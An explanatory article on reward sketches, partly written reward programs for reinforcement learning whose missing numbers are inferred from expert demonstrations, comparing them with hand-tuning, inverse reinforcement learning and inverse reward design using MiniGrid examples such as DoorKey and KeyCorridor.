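# Reward Sketches: Writing a Reward Program and Inferring Its Missing Parts from Demonstrations

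## What a reward sketch is

A reward sketch is a partly finished program for scoring the behaviour of a learning agent. A person specifies which events earn or lose points, in what order and under what conditions, but leaves some of the numbers blank. An algorithm then fills in the blanks from recordings of an expert doing the task. Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li of Boston University proposed the idea in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, which was released in December 2021 and published in June 2022 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence. The idea combines older work on inferring what an expert wants from what the expert does with older work on completing half-written programs automatically.

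### Rewards in one small task

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total. Zhou and Li's running example is DoorKey, one of a family of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door in a wall, and reach a green goal tile on the other side. It sees at most the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it, and fewer when a wall or closed door blocks its view.

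A state is the situation at one moment: where the agent stands and faces, where the key is, whether the door is locked. An action is one move, such as turning left, stepping forward or picking something up. A trajectory, written τ, is the full record of one attempt, s₀a₀s₁a₁…s_Ta_T. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A reward function f(s, a) gives a number for each state and action, and the total for an attempt is the sum f(τ) = Σ f(s_t, a_t). Training searches for a policy whose expected total is as high as possible. (Zhou and Li use a common variant that also gives credit for keeping the policy's choices varied.)

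According to the Farama Foundation's official documentation page, *Door Key*, a DoorKey agent that reaches the goal receives a default reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and an agent that fails receives 0. An agent that reaches the goal in half the allowed steps therefore receives 0.55, while one that unlocks the door but then runs out of time receives 0.

That makes learning slow. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and to earn any reward other than 0 it must happen to pick up the key, open the door, go through and reach the goal, all in a single attempt. Until then every attempt scores the same, so the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring an attempt that opened the door over one the agent spent turning on the spot. The Farama Foundation warns on its page that the sparse reward makes the task difficult for classical algorithms.

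The obvious repair is to pay for progress along the way, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose picking up the key earns 0.5, dropping it costs 0.1, and the goal is worth 1. An agent that takes the key once and walks to the goal collects 1.5. An agent that picks the key up and drops it again nets 0.4 every two actions, so four rounds of this already bring in 1.6. The more it juggles the key, the more it earns, and it has little reason to finish. Zhou and Li use this loop to show that the numbers in a reward program cannot be arbitrary. (The Farama Foundation's page lists the drop action as "unused" in DoorKey, presumably because the task never calls for it. The documentation of EnvPool, a library for running such environments, gives "drop an object" as a standard MiniGrid action, and the loop depends on it.)

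### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead gets the reward's numbers from an expert's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the usual version, given in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward function has adjustable parameters, and the method looks for the values that best explain a set of expert trajectories. An agent can then train on the resulting reward. This differs from behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's action in each situation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a recovered objective makes it possible to predict what the expert would do in situations the expert never met, where copied actions are of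 little help. A reward is also often a much more compact description than a policy, a point of Ng and Russell's that the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats. In DoorKey, for example, a policy must specify an action for every arrangement of the grid, while a reward may need only a handful of lines. However, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so IRL methods have to add assumptions to choose among the candidates.

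Recent IRL methods mostly represent the reward as a neural network. Zhou and Li object that people cannot read such a network, so they cannot easily impose a rule on it, such as that picking up and then dropping the key must never earn a positive total reward. A reward written as a program can express that rule.

### Programs with holes

Program synthesis is the task of automatically finding a program that meets a user's intent, expressed as some kind of constraint. In their 2017 survey *Program Synthesis*, Gulwani, Polozov and Singh credit a system called Sketch with pioneering programs with holes. Armando Solar-Lezama developed Sketch with colleagues and described the method in a 2008 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, and Zhou and Li take their notion of a sketch from that thesis. The programmer writes the easy parts and marks the rest as holes. The programmer also supplies a specification,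 either tests the finished code must pass or a slow but correct program it must match. A solver then looks for hole values that make the program meet the specification.

Solar-Lezama (2009), in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, gives a tiny case:

```
t = x * ??
assert t == x + x
```

The solver replaces ?? with 2 by alternating between guessing and checking. It starts with one random input and finds a value that works for it. If that input is x = 0, any value works. A checker then searches for an input on which the guess fails, such as x = 3, and adds it to the list of inputs the next guess must satisfy. Only 2 works for both. The loop ends when the checker finds no failing input up to a fixed bound. This can be quick on real problems. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a sketch of the AES encryption cipher for which the solver found more than 1,024 integer constants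 after trying only 600 candidates.

A hole can also stand for a choice. In another of Solar-Lezama's examples, the program must swap two variables without a temporary one, and each of three holes determines which variable the program overwrites next.

This works because the specification determines whether a filling is correct. Nobody has such a specification for a reward function. A designer who could write down the correct reward for every trajectory would not need to infer the missing parts.

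Programming by example requires less from the user, who gives the system a sample input and the desired output. The system then searches for a program that turns one into the other. *A Machine Learning Framework for Programming by Example* (Menon, Tamuz and colleagues, 2013) uses a list of Oscar winners with repeated names. The user shows a five-line extract next to the desired result, in which each name appears once with a count beside it ("Tom Hanks (2)"). Any one example rules out every program that gives a different output, but infinitely many programs still fit, including the useless one that prints the desired output whatever the input, so the system needs a way to rank them.

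A recording of an expert solving DoorKey lists states and actions. A reward program can run on that recording, but the recording does not include the rewards the program should output. It is also not a trace in the sense Gulwani and colleagues use, which is a step-by-step account of how the program should process an input. Zhou and Li assume that the expert followed an unknown policy that is optimal under some filling of the holes. The demonstration provides evidence about the numbers in those holes only through that assumption.

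### The problem as Zhou and Li state it

Here is a sketch for DoorKey with two holes, much shorter than the one Zhou and Li used:

```
reach_goal  => 1
pick_up_key => ?1
drop_key    => ?2
```

The names on the left are events. The designer supplies an event predicate, a small test that uses the latest state and action to determine which event has just occurred, if any. The program returns the number to the right of that event, or 0 if no listed event has occurred. Over a trajectory, it produces a list of rewards, one per step. The three events and the value of the goal are structure, which data does not change.

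Zhou and Li define the problem as a tuple ⟨e, ?ₑ, H, c, E⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the small sketch |
|---|---|---|
| e | the sketch | the three lines above |
| ?ₑ | its holes | ?1 and ?2 |
| H | the values the holes may take | any pair of real numbers |
| c | a symbolic constraint on those values | ?1 + ?2 ≤ 0 |
| E | a set of demonstrations | for example, ten recordings of an expert |

The constraint prevents the agent from gaining reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, because a pick-up followed by a drop can no longer yield a positive net reward. It also lets the programmer add knowledge that the recordings may lack. An expert who carries the key straight to the door never drops it, so the recordings contain no examples of a drop, the event whose reward is ?2.

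The first four parts define a problem that Zhou and Li call programmatic reward design. Any filling that obeys the constraint solves it, but they point out that the resulting reward may be no good for training. In the small sketch, ?1 = −5 and ?2 = 0 obeys the constraint. This filling subtracts 5 points when the agent picks up the key it needs, so finishing the task gives a total of −4, and the agent scores higher by standing still.

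More constraints would exclude that filling, but good values also depend on how the environment behaves, which the designer may not know. Zhou and Li illustrate this with a task that has a start A, a finish B and an intermediate event C. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching B, and is very unlikely to reach it while still exploring, the reward gives almost no guidance. Rewarding C as well can hurt training. If C is easy to trigger but the route through it succeeds less often than going directly from A to B, the extra reward draws the agent to the detour, and training wastes many attempts there. Demonstrations help narrow the choice of values because they show how someone who can do the task does it.

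What counts as a correct filling, once the demonstrations are in? Write l for a completed reward program and l(τ) for the total it assigns to trajectory τ. Zhou and Li define

p̂(τ | l) = p(τ) · exp(l(τ)),

with p(τ) standing for how likely the trajectory is under the environment's passive dynamics, that is, when no reward steers the agent. Each additional point of reward multiplies a trajectory's weight by e, about 2.7. The ideal program l* is the one for which these weights, without any rescaling, equal the probabilities of drawing each trajectory from the demonstrations. Taken literally, this is out of reach with a finite set of recordings. The exponential is never zero, so every trajectory that is possible in the environment keeps some weight, while ten recordings give all the probability to at most ten trajectories. Zhou and Li accept that a sketch may contain no perfect solution, and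 their fitting algorithm pursues a relaxed version of the goal.

A few months later, Zhou and Li (2022) published a second version of their idea in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. It replaces the free-form program with a reward machine, a finite-state automaton that outputs rewards as it moves from one state to the next. The machine is "symbolic" because its transitions may contain holes and conditions on the whole trajectory so far. The problem has the same ingredients, but a solution must pass the classic IRL test: under the completed program, the demonstrations must earn on average at least as much reward as the trajectories of any other policy.

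That is a much weaker requirement. If both holes in the small sketch are set to 0, only reaching the goal is rewarded. An expert who always reaches it gets the maximum reward of 1, so the filling passes. But this reward is sparse, much like the default one, and leads to the slow learning that the sketch was supposed to fix. The filling fails the 2021 definition, because it gives a successful trajectory only 2.7 times the weight it had under undirected behaviour, while the expert succeeds every time. The formal conditions therefore do not guarantee a reward that is useful for training, which also depends a good deal on the structure, the constraint and the fitting method.

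Zhou and Li's earlier work was new in treating the reward as an unfinished program and completing it from demonstrations. In their 2022 paper, they describe that work as the first to express reward functions using programs. This claim has to be read narrowly, since DoorKey's default reward is also a line of code.

The designer still had to write the structure, and both papers close with the same next step, reducing that work. The work grows quickly as tasks get harder. The 2021 sketch for DoorKey has five holes, while the one for ObstructedMaze, the hardest of the three test tasks, has twelve, plus code that revises the rewards for earlier steps each time the agent unlocks a door.

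## Choosing between hand-tuning, a sketch and inverse reinforcement learning

The sketch for ObstructedMaze has twelve holes, and the designer must write the code around them and find an expert to demonstrate the task. Filling in the numbers by hand would avoid the need for an expert, while giving the demonstrations to an ordinary IRL method would avoid writing the program. The three options divide the work between the person and the data differently, and they also go wrong differently.

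| Approach | The person fixes | The data fix | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned reward | Structure and all numbers | Nothing | A training run for every attempt | Numbers that suit one algorithm, or reward the wrong behaviour |
| IRL with chosen features | A list of features | One weight per feature | Demonstrations and fitting | A missing or badly chosen feature |
| IRL with a neural network | The network and its inputs | The rest of the reward | Demonstrations, often many, and fitting | A reward that nobody can read or constrain |
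| Reward sketch | Events, order, conditions and constraints | The holes | Writing the structure, plus demonstrations and fitting | A structure that no numbers can repair |

### Setting the numbers by hand

Most people hand-tune their reward functions. They write one, train an agent on it, watch the result, change a number and start again. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts by Booth, Knox and colleagues (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023), 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that even when a language model writes and revises the reward, later rounds mainly tune the coefficients of a weighted sum.

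To test how this affects the numbers, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. This is in effect a sketch with four holes and no demonstrations, so any problems come from the numbers.

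The experiments drew on 5,196 ways of setting those four numbers. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions with different algorithms, learning rates and discount factors (which determine how much less later rewards count). The researchers ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did at the real task, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated between setups. A designer who tunes the numbers until an agent learns well may therefore have found numbers that work only for that algorithm and those settings.

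In a second study, 30 experts chose the algorithm, the settings and the reward themselves. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm and settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task they had in mind. Booth and colleagues trace part of the problem to the experts' tendency to score each situation by how good it looked, whereas a learning algorithm adds up the scores over time.

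Reward values can look reasonable and be in a sensible order but still favor the wrong behavior. Suppose the agent gets 0 when it is hungry and thirsty, 0.9 when it is only hungry, 0.95 when it is only thirsty, and 1 when it is neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets about 0.9 per step without ever eating. If it goes to eat instead, it gains an extra 0.1 per step for about ten steps, or 1 point in all, before it gets thirsty again. It then has to walk back for at least three steps with a reward of 0, which loses it about 2.7 points. The agent therefore gets more reward by staying at the water.

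Published rewards for self-driving cars have worse problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took the nine reward functions for which they could compute totals and compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher total. The researchers also calculated how often a car could crash before each function would favour leaving it parked. Even the strictest allowed 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety hardly applies. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards had started with a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error.

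One reason to keep crash penalties low is that an untrained driver crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty can teach it not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. They also found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers who watch their agents notice and remove them. They accept trial and error when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what the task should be, which an algorithm that fits numbers to demonstrations cannot help with.

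### Fitting weights to chosen features

In the older IRL methods, the designer provides a list of features, which are measurable properties of a state, an action or a whole trajectory. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, w · φ, where φ contains the feature values and w contains their weights. The method infers w from the demonstrations.

The three-line DoorKey sketch from the previous section is exactly this kind of reward. Over a trajectory τ, its total is

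l(τ) = n_goal + ?1 · n_pick + ?2 · n_drop,

where each n counts how often the event happened. The counts are the features and the holes are the weights, with the weight on reaching the goal fixed at 1. The symbolic constraint ?1 + ?2 ≤ 0 is a linear condition on the weights, and a feature-based method could impose it too. Whenever each hole only multiplies something that the program can compute without knowing any of the holes, a sketch is feature-based IRL in another notation.

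Linear rewards are less restrictive than they sound, because a feature can be as complicated as the designer likes. Ng and Russell made this argument in 2000, and Shi and Knox (2026) repeat it in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. In Shi and Knox's method, people choose the terms of the reward and then say which of two invented trajectories they prefer. When the reward is linear, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane, so well-chosen questions can roughly halve the remaining possibilities each time. The method needs no demonstrations, so it can be used when people can judge a task but not perform it.

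Economists were fitting rewards of this kind before IRL had a name. In dynamic discrete choice, the analyst writes down a utility function with unknown coefficients, observes what people choose over time, and looks for the coefficients that make those choices most likely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces the method to work by John Rust in 1987. The standard model gives the probability of choosing action a in state s as

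π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where Q is the value of an action, including everything it leads to, and σ reflects how much the choices depend on things the analyst cannot see. The sum runs over all available actions b. Much of modern IRL uses the same formula. One group of economists used this general approach to recover Danish consumers' preferences about owning and trading cars, and then to predict what would happen if Denmark taxed new cars less and petrol more.

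Fitting a weighted sum also takes much less computation. The analyst can estimate once, from the data, how much of each feature a person can expect to accumulate after each choice. Trying new weights then mostly requires multiplication. Otherwise, each new guess at the coefficients generally means solving the whole decision problem again. Some methods reduce the number of guesses instead. *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses the results so far to decide which reward to try next, and finds several rewards that fit the same demonstrations. It leaves larger numbers of parameters to future work, and it does not handle constraints on the reward, which sketches rely on.

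In the economists' models, a utility function with the wrong form can bias the estimated rewards and make predictions about new situations unreliable, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. More flexible IRL methods rely less on the analyst's choice of form, but they generally give no statistical guarantees for such predictions. A sketch commits strongly to one form, so it carries the same risk.

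### When a hole sits inside a condition

The longer DoorKey sketch that Zhou and Li used in 2021 does not fit the linear pattern. Its penalty for closing the door works roughly like this:

```
close_door => if ?3 * times_closed + ?2 < 0 then 0 else ?3
```

Here ?2 is the reward for unlocking the door, and ?3, a negative number, is the penalty for closing it. The agent receives this penalty each time it closes the door, until the accumulated penalties would exceed the reward for unlocking. Without this limit, an untrained agent might learn to stay away from the door for good, just as a driving agent might learn to stay parked.

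Suppose ?2 is 1 and the agent closes the door five times. If ?3 is −0.3, the program penalizes the first three closings, for a total penalty of 0.9. If ?3 is −0.6, it penalizes only the first, for a total of 0.6. Doubling the penalty per closing has reduced the total, which could never happen if ?3 were the weight on a fixed feature. The total can also jump, as it does from 0.98 to 0.51 when ?3 goes from −0.49 to −0.51. Gradient-based methods have trouble with such jumps.

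The sketch is still close to a linear one. The condition only sets the maximum number of closings that count, which is three in the first case and one in the second. If the designer fixed that maximum in advance, "closings, up to three" would be an ordinary feature with a weight. Someone using a feature-based method could try maximums of one, two and three and keep the best fit. This is manageable with one such condition but much harder with several that share holes, because the combinations multiply.

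Formally, sketching is IRL, since an algorithm searches a family of reward functions for the one that best explains an expert's behaviour. Zhou and Li stress that their rewards need not be linear in features, unlike those in earlier IRL work, but neural-network rewards are not linear either. An ordinary reward function can also depend on the past if the state includes the relevant history, such as a count of door closings.

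The new part is how the designer describes the family of rewards. A program with conditions, counters and constraints is a natural way to write down what someone knows about a task, and it stays readable after fitting. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity of IRL.

Neural-network IRL, by contrast, needs very little structure from the designer. How well a flexible reward works depends heavily on the data. The largest published application of IRL that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports is at Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. With ten demonstrations per task, the neural IRL methods that Zhou and Li tried for comparison got close to no reward.

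### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses an already written reward as data instead of demonstrations. It treats that reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, taking into account where the designer expected to use it.

In their example, a designer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind. The robot later meets lava, which her reward does not penalise, so it may drive straight through if it optimises the reward as written. The training map had no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. Alice's weight of zero is therefore no evidence of whether she minds lava.

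The formal version assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]).

Here w̃ stands for the written weights, w* for the intended ones and M̃ for the training environment. E is the average over the trajectories ξ of a robot that follows the written reward in that environment. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a probability distribution over the intended one. The robot plans for the worst case among a sample of plausible weights, so it goes around the lava.

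The calculation takes a lot of computation, and one of the approximations reduces the method to IRL. In that approximation, the robot solves the training environment using the written reward, treats the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary IRL on them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps where 5% of the tiles were lava. Robots that used it entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This held even when the designer had forgotten that lava might exist and had not built a feature for it, although the method did worse when the robot first had to classify each tile as one of the known terrains. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. The experiments used only linear rewards and small grids, and the inference requires solving a planning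 problem repeatedly.

In a sketch, the designer decides which numbers to leave open as holes. Inverse reward design treats all the weights as uncertain and uses the training environment to infer which ones the designer had reason to get right. Combining the two could help, for instance, to find hand-set numbers in a sketch that should be holes, though the linear methods from 2017 would need extending first.

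Booth and colleagues see their study as support for inverse reward design, because their experts wrote rewards that only roughly indicated what they wanted. But the results also suggest that a written reward is less reliable evidence than the model above implies. The model assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind, and about half of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy was wrong even there.

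### Structure and numbers in KeyCorridor

Zhou and Li compared hand-set and inferred numbers directly in their 2022 paper. In the KeyCorridor task, the agent has to find a key in one of several rooms, unlock another room, put the key down and pick up a target object. They began with a plain reward machine for the stages of the task and set its eight values by hand. The reward was 1 for picking up the target, 0.5 for unlocking the door, 0.1 for opening a door and −0.1 for closing one. They then added counters, such as one for the doors opened before the agent finds the key, and conditions that use them.

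| Reward machine | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Set by hand | No success after 5 million steps |
| With counters | The same | Better |
| With counters | Two of the eight revised by hand | Better again |
| With counters | Inferred from demonstrations | Best |

The first improvement came from changing only the structure, and the other two came from changing only the numbers. The agent made no progress on this task until the structure changed, and better numbers then helped a good deal. However, Zhou and Li do not report results for a plain machine with inferred numbers, so better numbers alone might have made that machine work too.

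The two contributions are also harder to separate than the table suggests. According to the paper's appendix, the machine pays for opening a door before the agent has the key only if

n × (?8 − ?5) + ?2 > 0,

where n counts the doors opened so far, ?5 is the reward for opening one, ?8 is the penalty for closing one and ?2 is the reward for picking up the key. With the first set of values this becomes −0.2n > 0, which is never true. If the comparison used the same condition, adding the counters simply switched off this payment at the first stage. A plain machine could do that by paying 0 for the event, so part of what looks like a gain from structure may be a gain from a better number.

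One of the later revisions raised ?2 from 0 to 0.1. The condition then becomes −0.2n + 0.1 > 0, which is true when n is 0. Depending on whether the counter already includes the door the agent is opening, the revision may have switched one payment back on. Changing a number can thus change which part of the program runs. (The other revision lowered ?6 from 0.1 to 0, but the main text and the appendix seem to disagree about which event ?6 pays for.)

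The experiment shows that inference can find good numbers when the first reasonable guesses of two people who know the task well are not good enough. It doesn't show that inference beats hand-tuning in general, because it covered only one task and the hand-tuner got only two attempts. A more patient person might have found numbers as good as the inferred ones.

Zhou and Li also filled the holes with random numbers, subject only to the symbolic constraint, three times for each of two tasks. In a large DoorKey environment, agents trained on these rewards did better than agents trained on the default reward, but much worse than agents trained with inferred numbers. In a larger KeyCorridor environment, the agents trained with random numbers achieved nothing. So the sketch's structure and the constraint helped by themselves on the easier task, but the harder task also needed good values.

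### Which approach suits which task

Hand-tuning makes sense when training is cheap, nobody can demonstrate the task, or the designer is still working out what the task should be. It is risky when other people will use the reward with different algorithms. Before relying on a hand-tuned reward, the designer can at least train a second algorithm on it and check whether the reward ranks a few obviously good and bad trajectories correctly, as Knox and colleagues did.

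If the designer can list what matters and set any limits and thresholds in advance, IRL with a weighted sum of features is enough. It is easier to fit than a sketch with conditional holes, and economists have decades of experience with its pitfalls. If people can compare outcomes but cannot produce good demonstrations, the designer can fit the same weights by asking them which outcomes they prefer.

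A neural network is probably the better choice when demonstrations are plentiful, the relevant features are hard to name, and nobody needs to inspect the reward or guarantee that it obeys a rule.

Inverse reward design is for a designer who already has a reward function and is about to use it in a new environment. It is most attractive when a mistake there would be serious and some excess caution is acceptable.

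Sketches suit tasks where a program can reliably detect the important events, the designer knows how those events relate but not how much reward each should carry, and only a few demonstrations are available. They are most useful when the program's conditions also depend on unknown numbers, as with the limit on door penalties. Because the demonstrations can change only the holes, sketches are least suitable when the designer is unsure about the program's structure.

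## Writing the sketch and limiting its holes

Writing a sketch means listing the events, writing a predicate for each, deciding what the program must remember, placing the holes and constraining their values. DoorKey is small enough to go through in full.

### Choosing the events and writing their predicates

A sensible first list of events contains the stages of the task and every action that undoes one of them. In DoorKey, the stages are picking up the key, unlocking the door and reaching the goal, and the actions that undo them are dropping the key and closing the door. The sketch that Zhou and Li published in 2021 uses these five events. Every other action, such as turning round, earns 0 whatever values the holes take.

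Actions that undo earlier ones are easy to forget, because an expert rarely performs them. If the designer leaves out dropping the key, the program rewards each pick-up without penalizing the drop, so the agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. With that structure, the only way to fix the problem by changing the reward values is to stop rewarding pick-ups.

Each event needs a predicate that tests for the event, not just the action, because an agent can choose "pick up" while facing an empty tile, and nothing happens. Zhou and Li's predicate function takes the latest state and action, so it has to check whether a key is in front of the agent and whether the agent has room to carry it. *FORM* (2025), a paper on learning reward machines, uses a function that also takes the next state. This makes many predicates simpler, because the program can just check whether the agent now holds a key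 that it didn't before.

Small differences in a predicate can matter a lot. A MiniGrid door never locks again after the agent unlocks it, so the agent can trigger `unlock_door` only once per attempt. If the predicate instead fired every time the door opened, the agent could keep collecting the unlocking reward by repeatedly opening and closing the door.

### The DoorKey sketch line by line

With its notation slightly simplified, the sketch looks like this:

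```
 1  fun reward_fn(traj) =
 2    reward_fn(traj[:-1]) ::
 3    match pred(traj[-1]) with
 4    | reach_goal  => ?1
 5    | unlock_door => ?2
 6    | close_door  =>
 7        if ?3 * count(close_door, traj) + ?2 < 0
 8        then 0 else ?3
 9    | pick_up_key =>
10        if count(unlock_door, traj) > 0
11        then 0 else ?4
12    | drop_key    =>
13        if count(unlock_door, traj) > 0
14        then 0 else ?5
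15    | _           => 0
```

The input `traj` is the trajectory so far. Line 2 runs the same program on everything except the last step to get the rewards for the earlier steps, then appends one more reward, which the rest of the program computes. Line 3 calls the predicate function to determine which event has just happened, and the program goes to the matching line.

Lines 4 and 5 give fixed rewards for reaching the goal and unlocking the door. They don't check that the agent did things in the right order, because in this environment the agent can't reach the goal without going through the door, or unlock the door without the key.

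Lines 6 to 8 contain the limit on door penalties from the previous section. The expression `count(close_door, traj)` is the number of times the agent has closed the door, including this time. Take an unlocking reward of 0.5 and a closing penalty of −0.1. At the first closing, line 7 computes −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. This is not below 0, so the agent receives the penalty. At the fifth closing, the result is exactly 0 and the agent still receives it. At the sixth, the result is −0.1 and the program pays 0 from then on. The penalties add up to at most 0.5, so an agent that unlocks the door never ends up worse off for having done so, however clumsily it behaves afterwards. (In 2022, Zhou and Li changed the test slightly. The penalty then applies only while the sum is strictly above 0, so the same values penalise four closings instead of five.)

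Because the condition contains the holes, the limit changes with the values the fitting algorithm finds. Fixing the limit at five closings in advance would make the sketch easier to fit, but if fitting then produced a penalty of −0.3, five closings would subtract 1.5 from the total reward, three times the reward for unlocking the door.

Lines 9 to 14 give a reward of ?4 for picking up the key and ?5 for dropping it, but only until the agent unlocks the door. The agent no longer needs the key after that, so the program ignores it. Line 15 gives 0 for everything else.

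The program has to track how many times the agent has closed the door and whether the agent has unlocked it, which it does by searching the trajectory. The agent may not have this information. It may see the same view the first and sixth times it closes the door, yet it loses 0.1 the first time and nothing the sixth. Zhou and Li used two kinds of agent, one that receives the last four observations together and one whose neural network has memory.

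### Paying for exploration up to a limit

In KeyCorridor, the agent has to open doors without knowing which room contains the key.

It is hard to choose how much to reward the agent for opening a door. If every door gives the same reward, the agent may keep opening doors and never look for the key. If the agent is penalized for opening doors, it may not explore. The designer could work out the best route and reward the agent for following it, but that takes a lot of work and is useless on the next map.

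Zhou and Li's answer is to pay for doors until the payments become too large compared with the reward for finding the key. The numbering of holes starts again in each sketch. Here, as in the previous section, ?2 rewards finding the key, ?5 rewards opening a door and ?8 penalises closing one. The condition given there pays an agent without the key for opening its nth door only if

n × (?5 − ?8) < ?2.

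Suppose finding the key is worth 0.5, opening a door 0.1 and closing one −0.1. The left side is 0.2 for the first door, 0.4 for the second and 0.6 for the third, so only the first two doors earn a reward.

The condition includes the closing penalty to leave a margin. An agent that closes n doors instead of opening them and then finds the key receives n × ?8 + ?2. Zhou and Li want this total to be at least n × ?5, the reward for opening n doors and never finding the key. The comparison is 0.3 against 0.2 with two doors and 0.2 against 0.3 with three, so the program stops rewarding door openings after two.

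The 2022 version also subtracts the door payments from the reward for the key:

| Doors opened before finding the key | Paid for doors | Paid for the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The rewards for opening doors are in effect part of the reward for the key, given early. They give an untrained agent something to learn from, but an agent that reaches the key gains nothing by opening extra doors first. An agent that opens doors but never reaches the key keeps only 0.2.

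Once the agent has the key, the program starts a second count and limits the door rewards by the reward for unlocking the locked door. Zhou and Li treat the two stages separately because the agent may have noticed the locked door while looking for the key, and then it doesn't need to search everywhere again.

The 2021 sketch also keeps a set of the doors the agent has already opened, so that opening the same door twice doesn't count twice. Because the agent sees only the tiles in front of it, the program has to go back through the trajectory to work out where each door is relative to the agent's starting point.

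Once the holes are filled, the maximum number of rewarded doors is fixed. With the values above, it is two, whether the corridor has three doors or thirty. Zhou and Li expect a fitted program to carry over to a larger environment as long as the number of doors doesn't change too much.

### Changing rewards after the fact

ObstructedMaze is harder because it often isn't clear until much later whether an action was useful. Most of the doors are locked, each locked door has a ball in front of it, and the keys are inside boxes. The agent can carry only one object at a time, so it has to keep picking things up and putting them down.

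The first part of the sketch resembles KeyCorridor. The program rewards opening boxes and picking up or dropping balls and keys, up to a limit based on the reward for unlocking a door. The counters reset each time the agent unlocks a door. Once the agent has seen the target, the program responds only to picking up the target and to picking up or dropping a key.

The new part runs when the agent unlocks a door. The program finds the previous time the agent unlocked one and sets the exploration rewards since then to 0. It then goes back and rewards only the steps that helped to unlock this particular door:

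- opening the box that contained the key for this door,
- picking up the ball that blocked this door, counting only the last time,
- picking up the key for this door, again counting only the last time,
- dropping a ball for the last time before unlocking the door.

Here is an invented example in which unlocking a door is worth 1 and each exploratory action is worth 0.1:

| Action | Reward at the time | Reward after unlocking |
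|---|---|---|
| Opens an empty box | 0.1 | 0 |
| Opens the box with the red key | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Picks up a ball that blocks nothing | 0.1 | 0 |
| Drops it | 0.1 | 0 |
| Picks up the ball in front of the red door | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drops it out of the way | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Picks up the red key | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unlocks the red door | 1 | 1 |

When the agent takes these actions, the program has no good way to tell that the third is useless and the fifth is essential without planning the agent's route through the maze. After the agent unlocks the red door, the program can look up which ball was in the way.

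This makes the reward program harder to connect to a training algorithm. In DoorKey, the rewards for the first 20 steps are the same whether the program receives 20 steps or 200, so the algorithm can use each reward immediately. In ObstructedMaze, the reward for step 20 may change at step 150. The 2022 version therefore needs access to the training algorithm's stored experience to overwrite the old rewards. This extra mechanism doesn't always help, since agents in a larger maze did better when Zhou and Li removed it.

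### Symbolic reward machines

All three sketches search the past to determine the agent's progress. A reward machine instead tracks it by moving between internal states. In *FORM*, the transition that completes the task gives a reward of 1, and the others give none. If other transitions are rewarded too, someone has to choose the amounts, which are natural places for holes.

Turning a reward machine into a sketch is mostly mechanical. The designer gives the program an extra input q for the machine's current state, writes one branch for each state, and inside it writes one line for each move out of that state. The line contains the reward and the next state. Leaving out door closings for the moment, DoorKey becomes:

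```
fun reward_fn(q, traj) =
  match q with
  | before => match pred(traj[0]) with
      | pick_up_key => ?4 :: reward_fn(before, traj[1:])
      | drop_key    => ?5 :: reward_fn(before, traj[1:])
      | unlock_door => ?2 :: reward_fn(after,  traj[1:])
      | _           =>  0 :: reward_fn(before, traj[1:])
  | after => match pred(traj[0]) with
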